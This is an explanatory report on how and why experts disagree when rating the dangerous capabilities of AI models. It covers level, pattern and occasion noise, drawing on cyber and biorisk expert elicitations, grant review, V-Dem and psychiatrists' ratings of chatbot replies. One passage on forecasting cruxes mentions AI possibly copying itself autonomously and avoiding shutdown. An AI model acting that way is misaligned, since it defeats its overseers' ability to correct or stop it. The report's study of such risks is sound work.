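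As a result, correcting each expert for general severity would work badly. Subtracting the average gap of 17 points from Group A's final estimates would lower them to 11% on the easiest task, well below the chance of success without a model. Comparing increases over the baseline describes the dispute better. On every task, Group A's average increase after discussion was roughly three to seven times Group B's.

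Some of the pattern noise occurs between experts in the same group. Expert 1 went from 55% on Network Tools to 40% on Unbreakable, considering the second task more tedious than creative, even though the fastest human team had taken three times as long to solve it. Expert 4, in the same group, went from 42% to 50%. They were impressed by the tight restrictions the model would have to work around, but also suspected that the human solving time overstated the difficulty.

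Lorenz and Fritz put the same questions to AI models, each playing a panel of five security specialists with different backgrounds. The final averages from OpenAI's GPT-5.1 differed from Group A's by a mean of 5 points. Those from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 differed by 12.8 points and were generally higher. This does not show that Group A was right, since nobody knows the true probabilities and the AI estimates may rest on the same assumptions. On Unbreakable, the AI estimates were 51% to 61%, far above either human group's, so they apparently did not reflect the experts' doubts about that task.

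### How discussion affected the estimates

The experts' first estimates were independent of the group discussions only for the first task. Before giving their first estimates for Frog WAF, the experts had discussed four other tasks with the same people. To explain a first estimate of 37% for Frog WAF, Expert 5 cited these discussions as a reason to pay more attention to whether an exercise resembled a real network and less to how hard it was.

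Level noise and group influence are therefore confounded in both rounds. Group A may by chance have contained the people who took the benchmark more seriously, or its members may have persuaded one another. The first task does little to distinguish these explanations. The groups' first estimates for it averaged 30.7% and 25.3%, but the task was so easy that people with very different views might have given similar answers.

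Discussion brought the members of each group closer together. Within-group variance from system noise fell from 48 in round one to 12 in round two, or from a standard deviation of 6.9 points to 3.5, while the gap between the groups grew slightly, from 16.3 to 16.9 points. Expert 3 made the largest revision, raising the estimate for Just Another Pickle Jail from 40% to 55%, when the other two members of Group A had given 55% and 60%.

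The same thing has happened in grant review. For *Your comments are meaner than your score*, Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017) recruited 42 experienced US National Institutes of Health reviewers and had four panels score applications from the same pool. Discussion raised Krippendorff's alpha within panels from 0.09 to 0.55 on average, but lowered it between panels from 0.23 to 0.10. Before discussion, the panels were about equally severe, with average scores between 3.3 and 3.6 on a nine-point scale, so they disagreed mainly about particular applications.

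Agreement within a group can therefore make an estimate look more precise than it is. The overall average after discussion was 41%, with a standard error of 4.3 points if SaferAI's five experts count as independent assessors. If the two groups are the independent units instead, the average of their two averages has a standard error of about 8.5 points, though this figure is very rough because it comes from a single difference between the groups. A reader who saw only Group B's estimates would have had no sign of the problem, because its two members gave the same final estimate on four of the five tasks and differed by one point on the other.

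### Different readings of the question

Some of the measured noise may come from experts interpreting the questions differently. During the workshop they asked how strong the company's defences were, how long the criminals had and how skilled the criminals were at using a model. It was also unclear whether the imagined model could solve its hardest task every time or only once, and Murray and colleagues noticed that the experts made different assumptions.

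The published table has five complete rows and two partial ones, and does not appear to include the two experts excluded for misreading the question. Leaving them out makes sense for measuring differences in judgement, but an organisation that did not check for misreadings would probably see more noise. The effect can be large, as when Expert 6, who left early, lowered their estimate for the easiest task from 75% to 30% after five minutes of discussion.

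SaferAI later made the question more precise in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), specifying that the model solves its hardest task more than nine times out of ten and asking experts to consider what broader abilities this would imply. SaferAI also ran a later expert elicitation for *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025), which used a second benchmark, BountyBench, as well as Cybench.

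Hypothetical models would be hard to judge even with better wording. For each case, the experts had only a short description of one task and had to guess what else a model that could solve it would be able to do. Assessors of an actual model can examine its other test results and its transcripts. This evidence might reduce their disagreement, or it might give them more to interpret differently, so SaferAI's variance components may not apply to assessments of actual models.

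### Why the revisions are not occasion noise

The experts changed their estimates by an average of about 2.5 percentage points between rounds, ignoring direction, and left ten of the 25 unchanged. If the two rounds were treated as repeat ratings, occasion noise would be about 10 squared percentage points, a small part of the residual.

However, the experts heard one another's arguments between the two estimates, so their revisions may partly reflect those arguments rather than occasion noise. Expert 3's 15-point revision accounts for nearly half of the figure. The revisions could also understate occasion noise, because the experts had entered their first estimates only minutes earlier and could repeat them.

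## Assessors who rate higher or lower across the board

In SaferAI's pilot, level noise made up more than half of the system noise, because some experts gave higher estimates than others on most tasks. An assessor may rate high because of how they read the scale or because they think attackers are more capable than the other assessors do, and averages alone can't distinguish the two. Only the first is clearly a measurement problem, so it helps to know the cause before correcting the ratings.

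### Why assessors differ in level

Assessors can interpret the same verbal scale very differently. On the uplift scale that Anthropic's biologists used, a 2 means the model saves an expert meaningful time. One biologist might consider an afternoon meaningful and another a month. Even if they agreed about everything the model did, the first would tend to give higher scores.

Assessors can misread numerical questions too. Lorenz and Fritz found a systematic gap between AI and human panels in a ransomware study and traced it to an ambiguity about what assessors should take as given. When they clarified the wording and reran the AI panels, the estimates were consistent. Suppose an attack step succeeds 60% of the time once the previous step has worked, and the previous step works half the time. An assessor who overlooks the condition will answer 30% instead of 60%, and will be too low on every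 question of this kind.

The estimation method also matters. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, asked 11 reviewers to multiply the chances of several steps to estimate the risk that a lone attacker starts an epidemic. The instructions warned that this method tends to give low answers, because people forget that an attacker who gets through one hard step is probably skilled enough to get through the next. Reviewers could replace the product with an overall judgement.

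Assessors also start with different beliefs about how many people want to carry out an attack, how much skill those people lack, and how much of the missing skill a model can supply. These priors affect an assessor's ratings of every model, and they seem to have divided the pilot's two groups.

How panelists are selected determines which priors they bring. People who attend workshops on a risk may worry about it more than colleagues who stay away. If everyone on a panel came from such workshops, the members might agree with one another and still give high ratings on average, which would be apparent only when someone compared the panel with another one. Righetti deliberately chose experts whose published views differed, which probably widened the spread within the panel.

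Finally, a verdict depends on what the assessor thinks a mistake would cost. Let p be the chance that a model has crossed a capability threshold, M the cost of missing this and F the cost of a false alarm. Treating the model as safe has an expected cost of p × M, and requiring stronger safeguards has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F. Safeguards are the cheaper choice when:

p > F / (F + M)

An assessor who considers a miss nine times as bad as a false alarm should flag a model once the probability that it is dangerous reaches 10%, while one who considers them equally bad should wait until 50%. They will give different verdicts on every model between those thresholds, even if they agree on each probability. Asking assessors for their probabilities as well as their verdicts shows whether they disagree about the model or only about how cautious to be.

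### SaferAI's nine cyber experts

The pilot covered one step of an attack. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to a whole ransomware attack on a small business. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. As in the pilot, the study defined a hypothetical model's capability by the hardest benchmark task it could solve, and the experts estimated the risk if attackers used that model.

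The experts estimated probabilities, such as the chance that one step of the attack succeeds. They also estimated the number of attackers, how often each attacks in a year, and the damage from a successful attack. Estimating ten such factors for each of five benchmark tasks would have required 50 estimates per expert in each round, so the researchers left out steps that attackers already complete at least 85% of the time. For each remaining question, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between them. They worked separately, discussed their answers online, and then revised them separately.

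The experts disagreed much more about quantities than about probabilities. As the benchmark tasks got harder, disagreement about quantities grew, while disagreement about probabilities stayed about the same. Murray, Quarks and colleagues point out that this may be partly an artefact, because a probability cannot exceed 100%. An expert who starts from 25% can at most quadruple it, but can multiply the number of attackers by 50.

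The spread on any one question contains both pattern noise and level noise. Level noise is especially important here because the risk model calculates expected annual harm by multiplying the number of attackers, their attempts, the chance of success and the damage. An expert who is twice as high as a colleague on three of these quantities, and equal on the fourth, will report eight times the harm. If the expert is high on one quantity and low on another, the differences partly cancel.

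The researchers also tested whether experts were less certain when their best guesses were far from the group's average. For each expert, they correlated this distance with the width of the plausible range. The correlation varied from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38, so some experts gave wider ranges when they were further from their colleagues, while at least one hardly did. Giving more weight to experts with narrow ranges could therefore favour confident outliers.

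However, this correlation can't identify a consistently high assessor. An expert who was 20 points above the group on every question would always be the same distance from it, so the ranges couldn't correlate with that distance. Comparing the expert's average with the others' would show that the expert rates higher.

Some outliers may be mistakes. One expert's figure for the attack with AI was only a third of the baseline without it, and the researchers suspected that the expert had ignored the baseline.

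### Simulated experts

SaferAI also gave the questions to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which played five security experts with different backgrounds. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human estimates on average and never more than 15% away. Their quantity estimates were often lower than the human ones, by up to 70%.

These differences also compound. If the simulated experts were 50% lower on all three quantities, the expected harm would be an eighth of the human figure, even with identical probabilities. If they were 70% lower, it would be less than 3%. In the full risk model, the human experts' estimates sometimes implied increases in total risk more than ten times as large as those from the simulated experts.

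AI raters do not always give lower ratings than people. In the pilot's scenario, two other models gave ratings close to or above those of the higher-rating human group. The model, the prompts and the questions all differed between the two exercises, so any of them could explain the change. A correction for the "AI level" estimated in one study may therefore be wrong in another.

The five simulated experts also disagreed less than the nine people did. Their agreement could be genuine, but all five were the same model with different instructions, so they may have shared its tendency to rate quantities low. In that case, adding more personas would make the average look more precise but leave it too low. Using several models from different developers could at least reveal differences between models.

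### Experts and superforecasters on biological risk

Studies of biological risk have compared assessors from different professions. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) collected estimates of the risk of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000 people. The estimates came from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. The median expert estimated the risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments. The superforecasters gave similar estimates.

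Individuals differed far more than these medians suggest. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports a later survey that asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists a nearly identical question. The median was again 0.3%, but the middle half of the 77 answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range.

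Those quartiles combine the three groups, but most of the spread in Righetti's smaller panel was within professions. Six subject experts and five superforecasters gave 90% confidence ranges for each step leading to an epidemic. The uncertainty within each group was much larger than the difference between the groups, and in several cases two people's ranges did not overlap. All 11 had read a draft with Righetti's own estimates, which may have made their answers more similar.

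Whether the high or the low raters seem more responsible for the spread depends on the scale. In the 77-person survey, the upper quartile is 0.7 percentage points above the median and the lower quartile only 0.3 below it, which makes the high raters seem further out. The low raters seem further out in ratios, because the upper quartile is about three times the median while the lower quartile is a sixtieth of it.

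Much of this disagreement may have little to do with AI. Suppose one assessor puts the baseline risk at 0.005% and another at 1%, and both think a new model would multiply it by five. Their forecasts with the model are 0.025% and 5%, which are still 200-fold apart even though they agree on the model's relative effect. Dividing each forecast by the assessor's own baseline removes this kind of level noise, but the absolute forecast still matters for deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

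Parry and colleagues also asked the respondents to predict the results of the laboratory trial, so that they could check the forecasts. The trial had 153 novices, half of whom had AI models as well as the internet. The table shows the median forecasts for the share of novices who would complete all three core tasks.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
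| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' median estimates were 22 points higher than the superforecasters' without AI and 24 points higher with it. The two groups therefore nearly agreed on how much AI would add (10 points according to the virologists and 8 according to the superforecasters). They disagreed mainly about how well novices would do in a laboratory. The virologists do this work every day and may underestimate how hard it is for a beginner.

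The evidence for a difference between professions is fairly weak, because there were only 17 virologists. Comparing them with everyone else gave p-values of 0.065 for the forecasts with AI and 0.179 for those without, both above the usual cutoff of 0.05. The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups, and this order held in more than 75% of random resamples of the data.

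### Comparing assessors on shared cases

The simplest way to detect level noise is to have assessors rate the same cases and compare their averages. An analyst can then subtract each assessor's gap from the group average from their later ratings. Without shared cases, the analyst can't tell whether an assessor with a high average is severe or rated models that were more dangerous.

Estimating an assessor's severity from a few shared cases can be misleading. In the invented example with three assessors and four models, the expert panel averaged 6 points above the others' common average. Its first rating of Model 2 was 12 points above the average for that model, but on Model 3 the panel was 1 point below the average. Anyone who estimated the panel's severity from a single model would have mistaken pattern noise for level noise.

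The usual remedy is to remove only part of the observed gap. If the assessors have each rated *n* shared cases once, the best fraction to remove is:

L / (L + (S + O) / n)

The table uses that example's level noise (L = 25) and pattern noise (S + O = 48), and assumes the analyst knows both values and the wider pool of assessors' average rating.

| Shared cases | Fraction of gap to remove | Level noise left |
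|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | 16.4 |
| 4 | 68% | 8.1 |
| 20 | 91% | 2.2 |

Having assessors rate four shared cases would remove about two thirds of the noise that comes from some assessors rating higher or lower across the board. Anyone running a real assessment would also have to estimate the variance components, which is difficult with only a few assessors.

### Anchoring vignettes

When assessors cannot all examine the same models, they can rate the same short fictional descriptions, called anchoring vignettes. Survey researchers developed these to compare answers from people who use a scale differently, especially across countries. Each person rates the vignettes and the real case, and the analyst looks at where the real case's rating falls among that person's vignette ratings.

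For example, one vignette might describe a model that saves a trained biologist two days of literature searching, and another might describe a model that finds the fault in a failed experiment. Suppose two assessors both give a real model a 3. The first gave the vignettes 1 and 2, so they rate the real model above both. The second gave them 3 and 4, so they rate it level with the weaker one. The assessors disagree about the real model despite giving it the same score, and assessors who agree about a model can likewise give it different scores.

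The method assumes that people use the scale the same way for fictional and real cases, and that everyone who reads a vignette imagines the same thing. But the experts in the pilot pictured different models when they read the same description of a benchmark task. A vignette that states what the model did, for whom and with what result would leave readers less to imagine than one that gives only a benchmark score.

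### V-Dem's rating model

The most developed correction comes from political science. The Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem) project asks more than 3,000 experts to rate countries on matters such as judicial independence and political violence. Most countries and years have at least five experts, but most experts know only one or two countries well. To help make ratings comparable across countries, V-Dem asks some experts to rate a second country over the whole period, or several countries for a single year.

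Marquardt and Pemstein (2017), in *IRT models for expert-coded panel data*, tested six statistical models for combining these ratings. The simplest treats all experts alike. The fullest estimates each expert's reliability and the thresholds at which that expert moves from one grade to the next. In its standard form, such a model is:

probability of grade k or lower = Φ(t − b × z)

Here z is the case's position on an underlying scale, t is the expert's threshold between grade k and the next grade, and b is the expert's reliability. Φ converts the result into a probability using the bell curve.

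Suppose a case has a position of 1 and two experts each have a reliability of 1. The first has a threshold of 1.5 between grades 2 and 3, and so has a 31% chance of giving a 3 or higher. The second has a threshold of 0.5, which raises the chance to 69%. They perceive the case equally well, but the second gives a 3 or higher more readily. For a more serious case at position 3, the first expert's chance rises from 31% to 93%. With the same threshold but a reliability of 0.2, an expert's chance would rise only from 10% to 18%, so we would learn little about the case from that expert's grades.

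Separate thresholds can capture more than an expert's overall severity. An expert may use the lower grades like everyone else but reserve the top one for extreme cases, and subtracting an average would correct this poorly. Marquardt and Pemstein compared separate thresholds with a single shift for each expert in simulations based on V-Dem's ratings of political killings. Separate thresholds generally did better when experts differed moderately, and the single shift did better when they differed a lot. Both methods did better than simple averages when experts varied in reliability and in their use of the scale, and about as well when they did not.

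AI assessments rarely have enough data for the full model. In V-Dem, 1,048 experts rated political killings, covering an average of 83 country-years each. If nine experts each rated five AI models on a five-grade scale, there would be 45 ratings. The full model would need four thresholds and a reliability for each expert, which is 45 numbers before it estimated anything about the AI models. Its results would depend heavily on assumptions about how similar the experts are. Estimating a single shift per expert is more realistic for a panel of this size.

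### When the outlier is right

All these corrections move assessors towards the rest of the panel, which is a mistake if the rest of the panel is wrong. Marquardt and Pemstein's simulations can't show whether this happens, because they used the average expert rating as the true value. The researchers warn that experts who make the same errors will reliably agree with each other. A lone expert who ranks the cases correctly would then receive a low reliability score for disagreeing with them.

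The laboratory trial allows a direct test of correcting each group's forecast to the sample's median. With AI, 5.2% of the novices completed the core tasks. The superforecasters, the most accurate group, had predicted 16%, and the median for the whole sample was 27%. Moving the superforecasters up to that median would have doubled their error, from 11 percentage points to 22. The same correction would have reduced the error of the virologists, the least accurate group, from 35 points to 22.

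The trial result is uncertain. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded, as did five of the 76 without it, so a 95% interval for the AI group's success rate runs from about 1% to 13%. The virologists' forecast is far outside that interval, and the superforecasters' forecast is slightly outside it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* estimates in a pooled analysis that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI may therefore have helped a little, but the respondents still expected too many novices to finish.

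On another question, the people who expected more from AI were right. Most participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's earlier study thought AI would not match a top team of virologists on the troubleshooting test until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. Adjusting the few earlier forecasts towards the group's would have made them less accurate.

These results also suggest why past accuracy is an imperfect guide to whose level to trust. Parry and colleagues identified the 15 respondents who had best predicted the trial of novices in a laboratory. These respondents' median forecast of a major outbreak was 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for the full sample, but they still disagreed widely, with the middle half of their forecasts running from 0.01% to 0.725%.

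Correcting for an assessor's tendency to rate high or low is easiest to justify when assessors use the same grade to mean different things, because converting their grades to a common scale doesn't change their beliefs. It is harder to justify for probabilities. If two assessors understand the question in the same way, 10% and 40% are different beliefs, and moving the numbers closer together discards information about which one might be right. The correction can also change whether a system is judged to have crossed a capability threshold, so an organisation should ask the outlying assessor for their reasons before adjusting the ratings, and publish the original ratings as well.

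## Assessors who disagree about particular cases

Adjusting for severity works when an assessor's estimates are too high or too low by about the same amount on every case, but in many disagreements the amount varies from case to case. In the invented example below, a virologist and a cybersecurity specialist estimate the percentage chance that a group of novices would succeed at three kinds of attack with one model's help.

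| Assessor | Biological | Chemical | Cyber | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virologist | 60 | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Cybersecurity specialist | 30 | 40 | 50 | 40 |
| Specialist, lowered by 10 points | 20 | 30 | 40 | 30 |

The specialist's estimates are 10 points higher on average. Subtracting 10 from each makes the averages equal, but the two assessors still rank the attacks in opposite orders, and their gap on biological attacks grows from 30 points to 40. The mean squared gap falls only from 967 to 867. This drop of 100 is the square of the average gap, the most that subtracting a constant can remove. One assessor would still direct a lab to strengthen its biology safeguards, and the other its cyber safeguards.

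General leniency or strictness also seems to explain little of the disagreement between grant reviewers. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) analysed 89,284 reviews from four Norwegian research funders, with scores from 1 to 7. On average, a reviewer's score was 0.57 points from the mean score for that application. Adjusting for each reviewer's general leniency or strictness reduced this distance by about 0.009 points, or 1.5%. The figure may understate level noise, because reviewers saw different applications and a reviewer with a high average score may have received better applications. Each reviewer scored an application only once, so the study can't separate stable pattern noise from occasion noise in the remaining disagreement.

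### Shared and private taste

Hönekopp's 2006 study of facial attractiveness shows how repeat ratings make that division possible. Participants rated the same faces twice. Hönekopp used "shared taste" for the differences between faces that people agreed on, and "private taste" for each person's lasting preferences for particular faces. The two contributed about equally to the ratings. In AI assessments, they correspond to case variance and stable pattern noise, respectively.

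Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016), in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, repeated the procedure with 95 women, who rated 100 male faces and 100 abstract artworks on a seven-point scale twice, a week apart. Subtracting both the face's average and the woman's own average from her rating of a face leaves her private reaction to that face plus that day's chance variation. Only the private reaction should recur a week later, so the covariance between the remainders from the two sessions estimates stable pattern noise.

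About half the women rated by their own taste. Their variance components, in squared scale points, were:

| Component | Faces | Artworks |
|---|---|---|
| Case variance (shared taste) | 1.18 | 0.46 |
| Stable pattern noise (private taste) | 0.68 | 1.34 |
| Level noise | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Occasion noise, including small session effects | 0.52 | 0.70 |

Private taste made up 36% of combined private and shared taste for faces, and 74% for artworks. With only one session, occasion noise would have been counted as private taste, raising the figure for faces to about 50%. The stable share of pattern noise was 57% for faces and 66% for artworks. Leder and colleagues gave no confidence intervals for the components, and taste in faces has no right answer, so these percentages may not carry over to capability ratings.

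The other women were asked to rate each picture as they thought people in general would. Stable pattern noise was lower in this group, at 0.54 for faces and 0.97 for artworks, but most of it remained. People apparently have lasting disagreements about what the general view is. Telling assessors to apply a common standard instead of their own may likewise leave much of their disagreement in place.

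Personal experience may explain many such differences. Medical News Today describes a study of twins in which two randomly chosen participants agreed only 48% about faces, even after adjusting for each person's own inconsistency. The researchers attributed individual preferences mostly to personal experience rather than genes.

### Unequal expertise

AI assessors' relevant experience includes their professional training. This was a problem for the OECD when it asked computer scientists whether AI could answer questions from tests written for people. The computer scientists were rating AI capability, though not dangerous capability, and newer systems have long surpassed the ones they rated.

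In the 2016 pilot, which Baret, Révai and colleagues describe in a chapter on the OECD's methods, experts spent two days discussing the 113 questions of the Survey of Adult Skills. They judged whether AI could answer each question, choosing yes, no or maybe, and assumed that a team had a year and $1 million to adapt existing techniques to the test. In 2021 and 2022 the OECD repeated the exercise with an online survey followed by a three-hour meeting. It also used this format for school science questions and tasks from various occupations.

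Kappa was generally low. Between the pilot and the repeat studies, agreement improved on the literacy questions but not the numeracy ones. Baret and colleagues suggest that uneven expertise was part of the reason. A specialist in language processing may not know the latest results in computer vision, and so may underrate AI on a question that includes a picture. The OECD couldn't send each question to a single specialist, because many required knowledge of both fields.

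The experts also read the task differently. Some asked whether a system could answer these particular questions, while others treated the questions as a sample of a broader ability the system would need. In the 2021 study their numeracy ratings conflicted, but their written reasons and discussion showed that they largely agreed about what AI could do. An expert who required the broader ability might rate every question lower, or only some, and kappa can't distinguish the two.

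The OECD studies also do not separate stable pattern noise from occasion noise. The organisers invited experts to revise their survey answers after the meeting, but the experts did not do so.

Using only specialists would not necessarily bring agreement. Hesselberg and colleagues found that reviewers chosen for their knowledge of an application's subject disagreed about 15% more than general panel members. The researchers had expected the specialists to agree more. Specialists may notice debatable points that others miss, or the funders may have sent them the most complex applications. If the first explanation is right, adding specialists to a capability panel could increase pattern noise and still improve the panel's average, because each would contribute information the others lacked.

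### Different routes to harm

Assessors with the same expertise can disagree about which model is more dangerous, even if they agree about every test result, because they have different causal pathways in mind. Suppose one model is good at finding out why an experiment failed, and another is better at designing new molecules. An assessor who worries mainly about amateurs making a known pathogen will rate the first model as more dangerous, while one who worries about a trained team creating something new will rate the second as more dangerous.

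A 2023 project tried to trace disagreement about AI risk back to such differences. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 22 people with opposing views about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse) by 2100. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts, and the 11 concerned participants were all domain experts. In a format called an adversarial collaboration, the two sides spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and talking to find out together why they disagreed.

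The participants were forecasting catastrophes, not rating capabilities, but their answers show how much the gap between groups can depend on the question. The table gives each group's median.

| Question | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI outperform humans in over 95% of economically relevant cognitive domains by 2100? | 90% | 88% |
| Will AI cause an existential catastrophe by 2100? | 0.12% | 20% |
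| Will AI cause severe harm to humanity within 1,000 years? | 30% | 40% |
| When will AI displace humans as the main force shaping the future? | 2450 | 2045 |

The sceptics expected powerful AI as confidently as the other group did, but the groups disagreed about what would follow: how soon AI would far exceed human abilities, how often it would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Some of the contrast between the rows comes from recruitment, since the organisers chose participants for their disagreement about a catastrophe by 2100.

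The participants also looked for cruxes, which are questions that would mostly be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their forecasts the most. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous capabilities such as copying itself autonomously and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics found theoretical arguments unpersuasive but said they would respond to a real demonstration. The concerned participants would worry less if years of progress passed without one.

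The Forecasting Research Institute calculated that learning the answer to even this crux would narrow the gap between the median pair of participants only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5 in expectation, a reduction of about 5%. It noted that a single question is unlikely to narrow the gap much more when people disagree so strongly, because they would already disagree less if such a question existed. The two groups' best cruxes also mostly differed. The concerned group's tended to be about alignment research, and the sceptics' about lethal technologies and AI systems seeking power. Near-term economic effects and progress in many ordinary capabilities were weak cruxes for both groups.

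Misunderstanding doesn't seem to have been the main cause of the disagreement. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31, and each side could summarise the other's arguments well. Yet the sceptics' median forecast moved only from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three credited the growing attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4, which was unrelated to the sceptics' arguments.

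The participants forecast the same event twice but debated it in between, so the project doesn't separate stable pattern noise from occasion noise. Still, a gap of about 20 points that remained after eight weeks of debate is unlikely to be mostly occasion noise.

### Different weights on the same evidence

Assessors may notice the same facts and still disagree about how much each one matters. Suppose one grant reviewer deducts one point for each weakness and another deducts two. They will be one point apart on an application with one weakness and four points apart on an application with four. Their different weights produce pattern noise as well as level noise, because the gap varies with the case.

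Something like this seems to have happened when Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, reproduced the US National Institutes of Health's review process with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications. They found no agreement about the applications' quality. The reviewers had received the same instructions, but there was no consistency between them in how they converted strengths and weaknesses into a score. In Hamilton (2018), *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, Pier described the reviewers as "internally very consistent", meaning that each reviewer's scores matched their comments. Each may have had a lasting rule of their own, but nobody scored the same application again later, so the study doesn't separate stable pattern noise from occasion noise. According to *An experimental study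 of simulated grant peer review*, most research on the reliability of grant review also compares different reviewers rather than the same reviewer over time.

The finding of no agreement also depends on which applications the researchers used. The NIH had eventually funded all 25, so they were probably similar in quality, which pushes the ICC towards zero. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee demonstrated this effect in *Local versus global inter-rater reliability*, using 72 applications to another US programme. The estimated ICC for a single reviewer was 0.37 across all 72, but low, and sometimes exactly zero, when they kept only the highest-scoring ones.

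Psychiatrists judging the safety of AI responses also disagreed about the weights. For *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) wrote messages from imaginary users with problems such as depression, psychosis and ADHD, and collected 360 responses from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2. After a 90-minute calibration session, three psychiatrists separately rated every response on eight factors from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), without knowing which model had written it. The ratings are of what a model wrote, not of how much it could help an attacker.

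The ICC for a single psychiatrist's rating, in the version for absolute agreement, was low on every factor:

| Factor | ICC |
|---|---|
| Boundaries and ethical disclaimers | 0.09 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.16 |
| Severity of harm | 0.19 |
| Correctness | 0.20 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.20 |
| Relevance | 0.26 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.27 |
| Active listening | 0.30 |

By a common rule of thumb, anything under 0.40 is poor.

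Psychiatrist A's scores averaged 4.19 and Psychiatrist C's 3.64, a gap of 0.55 points. Adding 0.55 to all of C's scores would not have reconciled them. C scored 1.69 points below A on boundaries, so a gap of 1.14 would remain. On the two harm factors, C's scores were already the highest of the three psychiatrists', so the correction would make C more of an outlier. In the scoring guide that Jafari and colleagues published, a 5 means no foreseeable harm, so C was the most lenient psychiatrist on harm, despite being the strictest on boundaries. Jafari and colleagues instead take C's high harm scores to mean that C saw the most harm.

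Psychiatrist C gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2 on boundaries. In an interview, C explained that a high score required the model to remind users that it was an AI and not a professional. Psychiatrist A thought it was enough for a response to recommend professional help without claiming to be therapy. C gave a 2 to 96% of the responses that A gave a 4. Averaging those two scores gives a 3, but neither psychiatrist had described the response as the scoring guide describes a 3, with a partial disclaimer but still slightly too directive.

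Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists had incompatible clinical philosophies and that more calibration would not resolve their differences. That seems too pessimistic about boundaries. The scoring guide could specify whether a referral counts as a sufficient statement of the model's role. The psychiatrists might still dispute the rule, but they would be scoring the same thing.

The models' styles also affected the disagreement. The psychiatrists differed most about GPT-5 on boundaries, about Grok-4 on empathy and about Claude 4 Sonnet on the severity of harm. A panel's reliability on one model may therefore be a poor guide to its reliability on another.

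Disagreement also varied with the type of risk. On average, the psychiatrists' scores were 0.60 points from their shared mean for responses about suicidal thoughts and 0.57 for self-harm, compared with 0.46 for ADHD. The difference between suicide and ADHD has a 95% interval of 0.02 to 0.26. Jafari and colleagues describe suicide and self-harm as the areas of greatest disagreement, although in their figures disagreement was very slightly greater for hallucinations than for suicide.

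The psychiatrists agreed less about suicide than one might expect, given that the safety rules there are clearer. Jafari and colleagues suggest that the psychiatrists tolerated different levels of risk and had different views on how directive a model should be. Psychiatrist A first asked whether a response could hurt someone. Psychiatrist B worried that a safe but cold response would make a person close the chat and not try again. The same response to a question about ADHD may satisfy both concerns, but a response to a message about suicide that only gives a crisis line might satisfy A and fail B. The psychiatrists also had to imagine the user, and B pointed out that two raters might imagine different people.

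The psychiatrists gave these explanations in interviews after the ratings, and may have made their scores sound more principled than they were. Each psychiatrist rated each response only once, so the study can't separate stable pattern noise from occasion noise. C's nearly uniform scores are strong evidence of a lasting difference over boundaries. There is no comparable evidence for suicide, where some of the extra disagreement may be occasion noise.

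## Ratings that change from one occasion to the next

The psychiatrists, grant reviewers and cyber experts in the earlier studies never rated the same case twice under the same conditions, so some of their disagreement might have disappeared on another day. A retest can show how much, provided the assessors get no new information and, ideally, don't recognise the material. Capability ratings can also change because they depend on test results, and a model that takes the same test twice may get different scores.

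### Retests of professional judgement

Ashton (2000) reviewed studies in which professionals in medicine, psychology, meteorology, human resources and business judged the same material twice. Some studies repeated cases within one session, and others repeated the whole task days or months later. Average reliability differed between fields and between the two designs, and Ashton called knowledge of the subject "quite meager". *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* cites two of Ashton's averages, which appear in the first two rows of the table.

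The next two rows come from *How experts’ own inconsistency relates to their confidence and between-expert disagreement* (Litvinova, Kurvers and colleagues, 2022), which reanalysed two sets of repeated diagnoses. The last two rows come from *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, in which experts judged whether patients who died might have recovered, and *Application and Evaluation of an Expert Judgment Elicitation Procedure for Correlations*, which reports a rare retest of a formal expert elicitation. None of these figures concerns AI.

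| Judgement | Result of the retest |
|---|---|
| Medicine, average across studies | Correlation of 0.73 |
| All professions, average across studies | Correlation of 0.78 |
| Mammograms, 3 to 9 months apart | Median radiologist changed 21% of diagnoses |
| Spine X-rays, 3 months apart | Median reader changed 13% of diagnoses |
| Recovery after cardiac arrest | Median change of 0 levels, middle half 0 to 1 |
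| Correlations among young people with autism, 4.5 months apart | ICC of 0.22, interval −0.27 to 1.00 |

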